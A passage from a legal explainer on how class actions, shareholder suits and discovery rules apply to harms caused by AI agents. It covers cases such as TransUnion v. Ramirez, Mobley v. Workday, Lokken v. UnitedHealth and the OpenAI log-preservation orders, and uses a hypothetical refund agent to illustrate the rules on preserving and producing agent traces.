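| Numerosity | Too many people to join the suit one by one (40 is often enough) | 30,000 short refunds | A dozen short refunds |
| Commonality | A shared question whose answer matters to every claim | One faulty instruction behind every error | Several unrelated faults |
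| Typicality | Named plaintiffs with claims like everyone else's | Their refunds failed in the same way | A clerk, not the agent, made their error |
| Adequacy | Named plaintiffs and lawyers who will represent the class fairly | No conflict among the members | Some members gained from the fault |
| Predominance | Shared questions that outweigh individual ones | One formula gives each person's loss | Each refund needs its own investigation |

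Commonality became harder to prove in 2011, when the Supreme Court decided *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*. The suit accused Walmart of discriminating against about 1.5 million women in pay and promotion. Local managers had made those decisions at their own discretion, and the Court found nothing that tied them together. It contrasted the case with one in which an employer gives every applicant the same biased test.

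An AI agent is more like the test than the managers, because one model with one set of instructions handles every customer. But agents can treat identical requests differently, and operators often change their models, prompts and tools. If six versions of the agent issued the short refunds, the retailer could argue for six smaller classes or for none. A record of which version handled each refund could resolve that dispute.

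Plaintiffs also need a workable way to identify class members, although federal courts disagree about how strictly to apply this requirement. In March 2026 a Minnesota judge refused to certify a class of patients who said the claims administrator UMR had not fully covered care that reduces the risk of HIV infection. According to Bloomberg Law's *UnitedHealth Unit Defeats Class Bid Over HIV Prevention Coverage* (2026), the patients' expert had inferred from claims data why certain tests were ordered, and the judge did not consider this method rigorous enough. The expert would not have needed to infer the reasons if there had been records of them.

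A defendant can lose a class action even if its records are incomplete. In *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), workers at a pork plant sought pay for the time they spent putting on protective gear, which Tyson had not recorded. The Supreme Court let them rely on averages from a sample of workers. That ruling may not extend to agent operators, because employers have a legal duty to record working time and few operators have a comparable duty to log what their agents do.

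### TransUnion v. Ramirez and the 1,853

Even a certified class can shrink if the records don't show whom the error harmed. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a credit bureau's product that checked consumers against a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals, using only first and last names. In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because TransUnion's report marked him as a potential match. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts in their files, and a jury awarded them more than $60 million, which an appeals court reduced to about $40 million.

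To sue in federal court, a person needs standing, which requires a concrete harm. The parties agreed before trial that TransUnion sent the reports of only 1,853 class members to potential creditors during a seven-month period. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that these people had standing because sending a third party a false and damaging report resembles defamation. The other 6,332, or 77% of the class, had not proved that anyone outside TransUnion saw their alerts, so they could not recover damages for the inaccurate reports.

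More evidence about where the reports went might have helped the plaintiffs. Their claims covered 46 months, and they argued that TransUnion had probably sent many of the other reports outside the seven-month period. The majority called this a serious argument but rejected it because the plaintiffs had to prove that TransUnion had actually sent the reports.

Jones Day's *Supreme Court Narrows Article III Standing in Damages Actions* (2021) explains that the class also complained about the format of TransUnion's letters to consumers. Only Ramirez had standing for that claim, because there was no evidence that the others had even opened the letters.

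Suppose an agent writes false fraud warnings into 8,000 customer files. A log of the warnings would establish the error, but the operator's liability in federal court could depend on a separate log of who opened the files. If that log shows that only 200 warnings reached anyone outside the company, it could save the operator a great deal of money, but if the number is 7,900, the log gives the plaintiffs the evidence they need. People whom a federal court turns away for lack of standing may still be able to sue in state court, because states set their own rules on standing.

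### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and was rejected every time. He alleges that the software's AI discriminates by race, age and disability. Workday's tools score and rank applicants, so they are not AI agents in the full sense, but they raise the same problem because one system affects a very large number of people.

In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin preliminarily certified a collective action on the age claim. People have to opt in to a collective action, whereas members of a class seeking damages are included unless they opt out. Preliminary certification is also easier to get than class certification under Rule 23. In her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Lin reasoned that whether the AI disadvantaged applicants over 40 was a question common to the whole group, even if employers weighed its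 recommendations differently.

An applicant is a member only if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application and did not recommend hiring them. The AI's result must also have reached the employer or led to an automatic rejection. As in *TransUnion*, a bad result that stayed inside the system would not count.

Workday objected that the group might include hundreds of millions of people, because employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period. Lin answered that allegedly widespread discrimination was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case. She also thought Workday could probably find many of the applicants, because it hosted the data, could see which customers had turned on AI features and, with a customer's consent, could look up an applicant's skills-match score.

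More than 15,000 people have joined the collective action against Workday. On November 10, 2026, the company asked Judge Lin to break up the collective and to refuse to certify nationwide classes alleging race, sex, age and disability discrimination. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored the overwhelming majority of those who joined. It also points out that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data from discovery contains no ages, and even a detailed log can lack a field that a discrimination claim needs.

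Workday adds that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that had not. Because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing, this comparison can't show whether the software changed which applicants got those outcomes.

Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. Workday failed to remove claims under California law in June 2026, and in July Lin refused to let it appeal immediately on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. No court has found that the software discriminated against anyone.

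### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

In the other case, patients' estates sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. They allege that the insurer and its subsidiary naviHealth used an AI program called nH Predict to cut off coverage for care after a hospital stay. A spokesperson for Optum, another part of UnitedHealth, has said the tool is not used to make coverage decisions, according to the Becker's article *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

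In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed several state-law claims because federal law overrode them, but he let the plaintiffs' claims against UnitedHealth for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith proceed. UnitedHealth's coverage documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. A written promise suits a class action because everyone who received the document can rely on the same sentence. If an operator tells all its customers that a person reviews its agent's decisions, and nobody does, those customers have a similar claim.

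UnitedHealth wanted discovery to address first whether it had used the nH Predict program in place of physicians for the named plaintiffs. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused in September 2025, so the company had to answer questions about the whole proposed class before any judge had certified it. Her March 9 order, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2026), required UnitedHealth to produce documents on how the program works, what it was for and how staff used it. UnitedHealth also had to produce its internal AI Review Board's records on overseeing the program and the names of the board's members, but not the program's source code, data or underlying rules.

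Some of the records must go back to January 2017, although UnitedHealth says it began using nH Predict only in July 2019. Elkins wanted the plaintiffs to be able to compare the company's practices before and after it adopted the tool. A Senate investigation had found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this type of care more than doubled after the change. An operator that replaces staff with an agent may likewise need old records to show that the agent did no worse than the staff.

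Collective litigation is expensive long before a verdict. A judge gave UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over tens of thousands of documents (Hilton, 2026, *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*). Georgetown Law's list of filings, which runs to September 18, 2026, shows no ruling on class certification. Under the May *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs' motion for certification was due on December 31 and the case was expected to be ready for trial in December 2027. But in September, Judge Elkins postponed one expert deadline and told the parties to propose new dates for the rest, so both dates may be pushed back.

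### Settlements that require monitoring

A class settlement can include promises about future conduct as well as money. In its settlement with customers over the 2013 data breach, Target also agreed to appoint a chief information security officer and to maintain a process for monitoring security events and responding to threats.

SafeRent, which scores prospective tenants, settled a class action in 2024 over claims that its algorithm discriminated against Black and Hispanic applicants who used housing vouchers. It paid about $2.3 million and agreed not to use a score for applicants with vouchers for five years unless an outside organization had validated the score. A settlement over a faulty agent could similarly require outside tests before the operator turns the agent back on.

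These promises to monitor may be worth more to the class than the payments. A judge gave early approval in August 2026 to a $15 million settlement between the healthcare company DaVita and millions of patients whose data was exposed, according to Law360's *DaVita, Patients Get Early Nod In $15M Data Breach Deal*. Even with only two million patients, each would get $7.50 before lawyers' fees. But a promise to monitor binds only the company that made it, usually for a few years, and outsiders can rarely tell whether it is being kept.

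### Arbitration and other obstacles

Many customers can't join a class action because they have agreed to take disputes to a private arbitrator, one person at a time. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple sued over $30.22 in sales tax on a phone that AT&T had advertised as free. California law generally refused to enforce class waivers in such small consumer disputes, but the Supreme Court held that federal arbitration law overrode that rule. In 2018, the Court allowed similar waivers in employment contracts. A retailer could put an arbitration clause with a class waiver in its terms of sale and avoid most class actions over its refund agent.

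An arbitration clause binds customers only if they agreed to it. Bot Mutiny reports that a federal judge recently refused to order arbitration in a class action over subscription renewals for xAI's Grok chatbot because the sign-up page did not display the terms conspicuously enough. A stranger whose bank details an agent posts online usually has not agreed to any terms.

Companies also risk thousands of individual arbitrations at once. In 2020 a judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate separately with 5,010 couriers. At $1,900 per courier, its filing fees alone would come to about $9.5 million.

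Individual causation is a problem even without a waiver. In *Lokken*, UnitedHealth could argue that a physician would have ended some patients' coverage on the same day as the algorithm, which would require a separate inquiry for each patient. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) includes a theory of damages that could avoid those inquiries, under which members overpaid for a plan that was supposed to rely on physicians. UnitedHealth responds with the filed-rate defense, which generally prevents courts from second-guessing prices a regulator has approved.

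English law presents a similar obstacle. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the UK Supreme Court blocked a claim on behalf of about four million iPhone users over secret tracking, because compensation would require proof of what had happened to each user.

### The board's duty to oversee

Shareholders can sue over the same failure that harmed customers. In a derivative suit, they sue directors or officers on the company's behalf, and any money goes to the company. In a securities class action, investors seek compensation for themselves because the company allegedly misled them.

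Most derivative suits over poor oversight rely on *Caremark*, a 1996 decision by Delaware's Court of Chancery. Delaware law governs the directors of most large American companies. Directors are liable if they made no effort to set up a system for reporting problems to the board, or set one up and then consciously ignored it. Shareholders must prove bad faith, which is much harder than proving carelessness, and the judge in *Caremark* thought this might be the hardest theory in corporate law to win on.

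*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that a shareholder suit over a board's failure to monitor can survive a motion to dismiss. Three people died in a listeria outbreak linked to the ice cream maker Blue Bell. Managers had received reports of contamination for years, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about them. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case continue because food safety was essential to a company that made only ice cream. The defendants later settled for $60 million.

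Boeing's shareholders sued its directors after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. The Court of Chancery allowed their main claim to proceed in 2021 because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring airplane safety before the first crash and treated that crash mostly as a public relations problem. The case settled for $237.5 million.

A board whose company depends on agents could face a similar claim if it never heard about the agents' failures. The claim would more obviously fit a lender whose agents approve every loan than a haulage firm with one invoicing agent. But *Caremark* claims normally concern illegal conduct, and courts hesitate to apply them to ordinary business risks. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a suit over the hacking of the software company SolarWinds. The board had gone more than two years without discussing cybersecurity, but the shareholders hadn't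 shown that the directors broke the law or acted in bad faith. Few laws require operators to monitor agents, so shareholders would have a stronger case if they showed that the board ignored signs that agents were breaking another law, such as a ban on discrimination in lending.

### How shareholders obtain board records

Unlike most plaintiffs, shareholders can get some records before they sue. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets them inspect company books if they have a credible basis to suspect wrongdoing. In the Boeing case, they obtained more than 630,000 pages this way. Delaware narrowed the right in 2025, mainly to formal documents such as board minutes and the materials directors received. A shareholder generally can't use it to demand an agent's traces, but can use it to obtain a board report that summarizes them.

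Two UnitedHealth shareholders, a Swedish fund manager and Rhode Island's public pension fund, made their requests under the narrower law and still got enough for a 224-page complaint. The *Verified Amended Shareholder Derivative Complaint* (2026), filed on August 7, alleges that UnitedHealth cut off rehabilitation "in lockstep" with an algorithm's predictions and that the board did nothing about it. The shareholders say patients who appealed won 99.7% of the time. Patients with strong cases may have been more likely to appeal, so that figure, even if accurate, isn't the algorithm's error rate, but it would still have been a warning that the board should have asked about.

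The shareholders' complaint covers Medicare billing, competition law and a data breach as well as the algorithm. *Investor suit says UnitedHealth ignored governance, cybersecurity gaps for years* (Hughes, 2026) reports their allegation that UnitedHealth closed an internal audit of its Medicare billing, which they say had found at least $200 million in unsupported diagnosis codes. A company that turned off an agent's monitor after it detected problems could face the same accusation.

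Citing a 2020 Delaware decision, the complaint also asks the court to infer that any helpful information missing from the records UnitedHealth produced does not exist. If directors discussed the algorithm at length but nobody recorded the discussion, they may have trouble getting the case dismissed.

UnitedHealth must also defend a narrowed suit in which CalPERS, California's public pension fund, alleges that the company deceived investors, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Rules UnitedHealth Must Face Shareholder Suit by CalPERS* (2026). A company in this position may have to pay customers, investors and several sets of lawyers over related conduct.

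Board records can also protect directors. If the minutes show that the board received a quarterly report on errors by the company's AI agents, asked about a rise in wrongful denials and had the agent responsible suspended, a claim of bad faith will probably fail, even if the suspension came too late for some customers. If the board received the same report and the minutes record no response, shareholders have evidence that the directors knew about the errors.

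## What discovery rules require operators to keep and hand over

Shareholders can sometimes read a company's board papers before they sue, but a customer whose refund was $20 short usually can't see the operator's records until discovery. The agent's traces may be gone by then. The federal rules address this risk mainly by requiring a party to keep relevant evidence once it expects a lawsuit. They help much less when nobody recorded the evidence.

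### When the duty to preserve begins

The duty to preserve records comes mainly from court decisions. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which governs lost electronic data, leaves that duty in place without creating a new one, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015). *Notes on 2006 amendments to FRCP 37(f) (now 37(e))* lists statutes, regulations and court orders as other possible sources of the duty. For example, an operator that must keep records under Colorado's new law has to keep them even if no one threatens to sue.

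The court-made duty to preserve records begins when a party reasonably anticipates litigation. The law firm Kilpatrick's guide, *Discoverability of Generative AI Prompts and Outputs*, lists common triggers, including a subpoena, a formal investigation, and a potential claim that the company knows or should know about. Courts apply the same test to AI records as to email.

One complaint about a missing $20 probably wouldn't make a retailer expect a lawsuit, because shops receive such complaints every day. A lawyer's letter would, and an internal report that the refund agent had underpaid 30,000 people most likely would too.

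Detection time therefore affects which records survive. Suppose the retailer's system deletes traces after seven days. If a monitor finds the fault on day one, the retailer can save all the traces. If the retailer first learns of the fault on day 20, the traces from roughly the first 12 days are gone, but the retailer breached no duty by losing them unless it should have expected a claim sooner. The plaintiffs would point to the 300 complaints that arrived in the first week as evidence that it should have.

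The duty to preserve evidence also has limits. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003), an employment case about deleted emails, a federal judge in New York described it as covering "unique, relevant evidence that might be useful to an adversary". For example, a retailer facing a suit over refunds can continue deleting the traces of an agent that books meeting rooms.

### What a litigation hold has to stop

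Once the duty to preserve evidence begins, the operator needs a litigation hold, the internal order that suspends deletion. The main hazard is automatic deletion, because telling employees not to delete anything achieves little if a vendor's settings keep erasing the data. Some AI tools delete their data quickly or overwrite it as people work, and others keep it only in audit logs that a customer has to switch on, according to the law firm K&L Gates' *Litigation Minute* (2026).

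The New York Times made a mistake of this kind in its copyright suit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Its staff use an internal tool called ChatExplorer to send requests to OpenAI's models. The newspaper's lawyers ordered a hold on the tool's logs, but the employee responsible for it believed a one-year retention policy already covered them. The logs were actually in a storage area that deleted entries after 90 days. OpenAI alleged that about five months of logs were missing, from November 2023 to March 2024. The newspaper then moved the logs to an area with 360-day retention and copied them to another with ten-year retention, according to Wang's *Opinion & Order Re: NYT ChatExplorer Logs* (2025).

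Kilpatrick cites a 2024 Delaware decision, *Goldstein v. Denner*, in which the court held that an organization that circulates a hold notice must also make sure that the recipients understand and follow it, and must change its routine deletion. Someone therefore has to check the actual deletion setting. Kilpatrick's checklist for holds covers prompts, outputs, logs, metadata and any documents that evaluate them. It is written for chat tools, so an agent's operator would also want to list tool calls and human approvals. Otherwise the operator might save the instruction to issue a refund but lose the record of the payment.

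### The early conference and the first disclosures

After the plaintiff files, Rule 26(f) requires the two sides' lawyers to confer about discovery at least 21 days before the judge's scheduling conference and then submit a discovery plan, as *FRCP 26 Discovery* summarizes. The plan must cover preserving electronic data. Since 2015 the judge's scheduling order may cover it too, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The 2015 Amendments to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* (2015).

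This meeting is a good time to ask which agent handled a transaction, what it recorded and how long the records last. The law firm Morgan Lewis recommends raising AI logs there and points out that plaintiffs must also keep and produce their own AI records (*Evolving Discovery Strategies for the AI Era*, 2026).

An operator that waits until the lawyers meet to begin saving traces may lose them. The scheduling order is normally due 90 days after the first defendant receives the complaint, or 60 days after a defendant first appears in court if that is earlier. The lawyers must meet at least 21 days before the order is due, so they may meet as late as 69 days after the complaint arrives. If the operator keeps traces for only 30 days, those that existed when the complaint arrived would be deleted before the meeting unless a hold was in place.

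Each side must also disclose some information without waiting for a request. Rule 26(a), reproduced in the University of Iowa's *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*, requires a party to provide or describe the documents and data it may use to support its case. An operator that plans to defend itself with its traces must therefore reveal early that it has them. It doesn't have to volunteer traces that hurt its case, so the plaintiff needs to ask for those.

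### Relevance and proportionality

Rule 26(b)(1) defines what a party can ask for. The material must be relevant to a claim or defense, must not be privileged (privilege protects mainly communications with lawyers), and must be proportional to the needs of the case. To judge proportionality, courts consider:

- the importance of the issues
- the amount of money in dispute
- each side's access to the information
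- each side's resources
- how much the material would help to resolve the case
- whether the burden of producing it outweighs the likely benefit

In a suit over an agent, the plaintiff's limited access to information usually supports broader discovery, because only the operator and its vendors can see what the agent did. A small amount in dispute may support narrower discovery. A judge might give one customer with a $20 claim only the trace of her own refund, but give a proposed class the traces of every refund from the 20 days the fault lasted.

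An operator that objects to the burden of producing traces needs to quantify it. Wang required the side that wanted the ChatExplorer logs to show that they were relevant. If it had shown this, the other side would have had to show that producing them was too burdensome. An engineer's estimate of the hours needed to export the traces is likely to persuade a judge more than a lawyer's statement that there are a lot of them.

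### Requests for data, and logs that a vendor holds

The plaintiff asks for traces under Rule 34, which covers electronic information stored in any medium from which someone can obtain it. If the request doesn't specify a format, the operator may produce the data in the form it ordinarily keeps or in another reasonably usable form, according to the e-Discovery Team's *Rule 34*. Format matters for traces because their value lies in the links between entries. An expert can use a structured file to follow 30,000 refunds from instruction to payment, but screenshots of the same material would be nearly useless. The rule's drafters warned in 2006 against converting data into a form harder to use.

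Rule 34 applies only to material in the operator's "possession, custody, or control". Many operators rent their agents, so the developer or a cloud company may hold the logs. Courts disagree about what counts as control. *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases* (Favro, 2026) contrasts two decisions about employees' phones. In *Allergan v. Revance* (2025), a court-appointed special master in Tennessee refused to make a company search its employees' personal devices, because the company's policies gave it no legal right to the data. In *Miramontes v. Peraton* (2023), a federal court in Texas found that a company controlled an employee's deleted text messages because he had used his phone for company business.

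If the retailer's contract lets it export traces from the developer's platform, the retailer controls them under either approach. Control is harder to determine if the contract doesn't mention traces but the developer supplies them whenever the retailer asks. A court that looks at practice might find control, while one that requires a legal right might not. The retailer probably doesn't control logs that the developer keeps for its own purposes and never shares. To get those logs, the plaintiff would have to subpoena the developer, which may have had no reason to expect a lawsuit and may already have deleted them.

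Kilpatrick advises companies to find out whether they can order the vendor to stop deleting data, or must copy it out themselves, before they tell a court that a litigation hold is in place. An operator can negotiate this more easily before it signs the contract than after an accident.

### No general duty to create records

Discovery rules generally require a party to keep and produce existing records, not to create new ones. Proskauer's *Discovery Ruling Raises Significant Privacy and eDiscovery Concerns* (2007) cites two decisions for this limit, including *Paramount Pictures v. Replay* (2002). In that case, a magistrate judge had ordered the maker of the ReplayTV video recorder to collect data on what its customers watched, which would have meant writing new software. District Judge Florence-Marie Cooper overturned the order because the data did not yet exist.

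An operator whose agent never generated a trace can therefore answer a request for one by stating that it has none. The plaintiff may still argue that a careful business would have kept one, but that is a question of negligence, which the discovery rules don't cover.

### Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell

Five years later, the same judge had to decide a borderline case under that rule. Film studios had sued the operators of TorrentSpy, a search engine for files used to download films, alleging that the site helped its users infringe copyright. The studios wanted to know which files visitors had requested and when. TorrentSpy's server software could log this, but the operators had not used that feature. The data from each request stayed in the server's random access memory (RAM) for up to six hours.

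In May 2007, Magistrate Judge Jacqueline Chooljian ordered TorrentSpy to start saving data held in RAM and to hand it over with visitors' internet addresses masked. She reasoned that the data already existed, so a log of it would not be a new document.

In *Columbia Pictures, Inc. v. Bunnell*, Cooper (2007) upheld the order. She rejected TorrentSpy's argument that information is "stored" only if it is kept for later retrieval, finding nothing in Rule 34 to support it. The rule covers any medium from which a party can obtain information, and nobody disputed that TorrentSpy could copy the data out of RAM. Cooper also relied on an appeals court's earlier ruling that loading a program into RAM counts as making a copy under copyright law.

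TorrentSpy had recently begun sending its visitors' requests through an outside company, so the data no longer reached its own servers. The court found that TorrentSpy still controlled the data because it could switch the traffic back whenever it liked. An operator that moves its agent's logs to a vendor during a lawsuit should expect a similar ruling.

The digital rights group EFF objected that a court would never force a company to record its telephone calls. EFF's *Public Interest Groups Urge Court to Block Radical Expansion of Discovery Rules* warned that companies might have to store huge amounts of data. The worry was reasonable, since almost everything a computer does passes through RAM. If passing through RAM were enough to make data subject to discovery, the rule against forcing parties to create records would mean very little.

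Both judges tried to prevent that reading. Chooljian relied on the importance of the data, the lack of another source and TorrentSpy's failure to give credible evidence of an undue burden. Cooper wrote that the decision placed no additional burden on anyone outside the case. Chooljian also declined to punish TorrentSpy for not saving the data earlier. Her reasons included that the studios had not specifically asked for data held only in RAM and that no preservation order had covered such data, according to the passage quoted in Security Kernels' *Battering Ram* (2007).

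For agents, *Bunnell* matters most when a product can record traces but the operator has left the feature off. A plaintiff with a pending case could ask the judge to order the operator to turn it on, particularly if the agent is still making the same mistake. But other judges don't have to follow a district court's decision, and today the operator could also rely on the proportionality test that the 2015 amendments wrote into Rule 26(b)(1).

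Such an order can't recover records of what the agent did before logging began. If the refund agent's fault ended on day 20, a log that starts six months later shows only how the agent behaves by then, perhaps with a different model. K&L Gates advises companies to "enable logging where necessary" as soon as they anticipate a lawsuit. This is a sensible precaution, but *Bunnell* doesn't establish a duty to enable logging without a court order.

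### OpenAI's order to stop deleting

The most important recent rulings on AI logs come from the copyright suits that the Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI. The rulings concern chatbot conversations and contain no findings about agents or negligence, but a log of prompts and outputs is similar enough to an agent's trace that other judges could find them useful.

In January 2025 the publishers complained that OpenAI was deleting ChatGPT conversations. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to keep them all, but asked whether it could separate or anonymize the ones users had asked it to delete. OpenAI cited its users' wishes and numerous privacy laws. Four months later it still had not told her whether it had taken, or would take, steps to save the data.

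On May 13, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Wang, 2025), Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order covered conversations that users had deleted and ones that privacy laws might require OpenAI to erase. Within days, OpenAI asked her to reconsider, and she refused.

Agent operators could face a similar order, so they need a way to pause deletion for part of their data. An operator that can save only the refund agent's traces can better oppose an order to save everything. The order against OpenAI required it to keep logs it was already making, not to record anything new. It doesn't suggest that a business that neither faces nor expects a lawsuit must keep its traces forever.

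OpenAI's duty to keep saving new logs ended on September 26, 2025, under an agreement that Wang approved on October 9. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved and continue saving data from certain accounts. The agreement excluded requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, according to Maatman, Donoho and Ryan in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. These terms show that a broad hold can be narrowed once both sides know what the data contain, but because the parties negotiated them, they don't show what Wang would have decided if the publishers had refused to agree.

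### The 20 million conversations

The publishers next wanted to see some of the conversations OpenAI had kept. There were tens of billions, and the dispute centered on a sample of 20 million. In November, Wang's order in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* required OpenAI to produce the entire sample after removing identifying details.

OpenAI (2025) objected that more than 99.99% of the 20 million conversations were unrelated to the case, which would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant ones. OpenAI proposed to search for conversations that involved the publishers' work and hand over only those.

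District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection in January 2026, writing that Wang's rulings were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Conversations without the publishers' content could still matter because OpenAI claimed fair use, a defense that depends partly on how its product uses copyrighted work and affects the market for it.

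The same argument could apply to an operator's successful transactions. If the retailer claims that its agent is 99.9% accurate, it puts the correct refunds in issue along with the wrong ones, and a plaintiff will want to check them. But the ruling doesn't make every trace relevant. A customer who complains about a March refund would need a reason to see October traces from a different version of the agent.

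In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes these logs as "recently discovered". A company that doesn't know what its systems have stored can't promise a court that it has produced everything. In July the publishers asked for sanctions, alleging that OpenAI had misrepresented for two years how well it could search its data and logs, according to *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI in a high-stakes AI copyright fight* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026).

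### Why the ChatExplorer logs stayed private

OpenAI and Microsoft also asked the Times for every ChatExplorer prompt and output, more than 80,000 entries, to show that their models helped journalists. Wang denied the request in September 2025. She explained that fair use concerns what the alleged copier does with the work, so how the newspaper's own staff used the models was irrelevant. The logs would also have been redundant, because nobody disputed that the staff used the models for ordinary tasks.

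She added that the request would have been disproportionate even if the logs had been relevant. Lawyers would have to check each entry for legal advice and confidential sources. At one minute per entry, this would take about 1,333 hours and cost roughly $1 million at $750 an hour. The five missing months didn't matter either, because the logs were irrelevant.

Although 80,000 entries were too many, 20 million conversations were not, partly because nobody had to read them all. At a minute each, that would have taken 333,000 hours and cost $250 million. OpenAI's users were not talking to its lawyers, so the conversations needed no privilege review, and software could remove the personal details. The conversations were also more relevant, because ChatGPT's outputs were part of the alleged infringement.

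Logs of internal AI tools can still be discoverable after this ruling. If an internal agent caused the harm, its traces are the central evidence. The ruling helps an operator more when the opponent wants to look through unrelated uses of AI, or when the agent works with legal documents that people would have to review one at a time.

### Sampling, de-identification and protective orders

Sampling can answer much of the complaint about burden. In another copyright case, *Concord v. Anthropic*, the judge used Cochran's formula, a standard way to calculate a sample size, and later ordered Anthropic to produce a sample of five million records. The formula is

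*n* = *z*² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*²

*n* is the number of records, *p* is the expected share with the feature of interest, *e* is the acceptable margin of error, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If the share is unknown, statisticians set *p* to 0.5, which gives the largest sample.

Suppose the retailer and its customers disagree about how often the agent underpaid during 30,000 refunds. To estimate the rate with a margin of error of five percentage points, the formula requires a sample of about 385 traces. At Wang's rates, lawyers could review them in under seven hours for about $4,800. Reviewing all 30,000 would cost $375,000, in a case worth $600,000.

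A sample of 385 traces is too small to reliably catch rare faults. If a fault appears in one trace in 10,000, the sample will probably contain no examples, while 20 million traces would contain about 2,000. This helps explain why publishers looking for copied articles wanted so many conversations. A sample also can't identify everyone who lost money, but the retailer could do that by having software compare each refund with the original order, without a lawyer reading the traces.

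A sample may also be unrepresentative if the operator has already deleted some records, because the conversations people delete may differ from the ones they keep. According to Maatman and colleagues, when Wang refused to narrow her preservation order, she considered it too early to decide whether the two differed.

De-identification and protective orders help protect privacy. A protective order limits who may see the evidence and how they may use it. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the three safeguards that Wang considered sufficient to protect ChatGPT's users: the reduction from tens of billions of conversations to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and the protective order already in force.

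Agent traces may be harder to de-identify than chats. The account number that an agent paid is personal data, and it may also prove that the agent paid the wrong person. An operator could replace customers' details with codes, using the same code for each customer throughout, so that an expert can still match payments to orders. De-identification takes time. OpenAI had spent two and a half months processing its 20 million conversations when Wang ordered it to produce them.

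Foreign privacy law doesn't automatically block an American court's order. TorrentSpy kept its servers in the Netherlands and argued that Dutch law prohibited disclosure. Cooper found that it had not proved this, and noted that American courts can order a party to produce evidence even if producing it may violate a foreign statute. Courts weigh the conflict case by case. An operator with European customers is likely to do better by offering masked data or a geographic exclusion than by refusing to produce anything.

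### Disclosure in England

In England and Wales, the duty to preserve documents begins when a party contemplates litigation, and the party's solicitors must tell it about the duty. Lewis Silkin's *The duty to preserve documents* (2026) explains that the duty covers electronic documents that a retention policy would otherwise delete. The rules are more specific in the Business and Property Courts, which hear most large commercial cases. Parties there must suspend relevant deletion, notify employees and former employees in writing, and take reasonable steps to stop third parties from destroying documents held on the party's behalf. An operator would therefore find it hard to justify overlooking documents that its agent vendor holds for it.

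English rules define a document as anything in which information of any description is recorded, so a trace qualifies. Like the American rules, the definition covers only what has been recorded, which leaves a gap when an agent never logged its work. As of August 2026, Lewis Silkin knew of no English decision on preserving generative-AI records.

A larger difference is that an American plaintiff generally has to request damaging evidence, while English parties may have to disclose, without being asked, documents that harm their own case. If the retailer's staff knew of traces showing the refund fault, an English court would usually expect the retailer to disclose them even if the customer didn't know traces existed.

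Misunderstanding these duties does not excuse a breach. In *Provimi France v Stour Bay* (2022), a company's in-house lawyer, who was unfamiliar with common-law procedure, did not fully understand the advice about which documents to keep. The company issued no litigation hold and permanently deleted potentially relevant documents under its ordinary retention policy.

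## What happens in court when the record is missing

The consequences of a missing trace depend on when and why it went missing. The retailer with the refund agent may have destroyed the trace after it should have expected a lawsuit, deleted it earlier under an ordinary seven-day policy, or never recorded it. American federal rules penalize only the destruction of evidence that a party already had a duty to preserve. Some other rules go further, mostly for hospitals, doctors and trucking companies, which the law already requires to keep records.

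### Rule 37(e), step by step

Spoliation is the loss or destruction of evidence that a party had a duty to preserve. Rule 37(e) sets the consequences when that evidence is electronic. According to *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the journal *Judicature*, a court can act under the rule only if four conditions hold:

- The party should have preserved the data because a lawsuit was under way or reasonably expected.
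- The data is lost.
- The party failed to take reasonable steps to keep it.
- Further discovery cannot restore or replace it.

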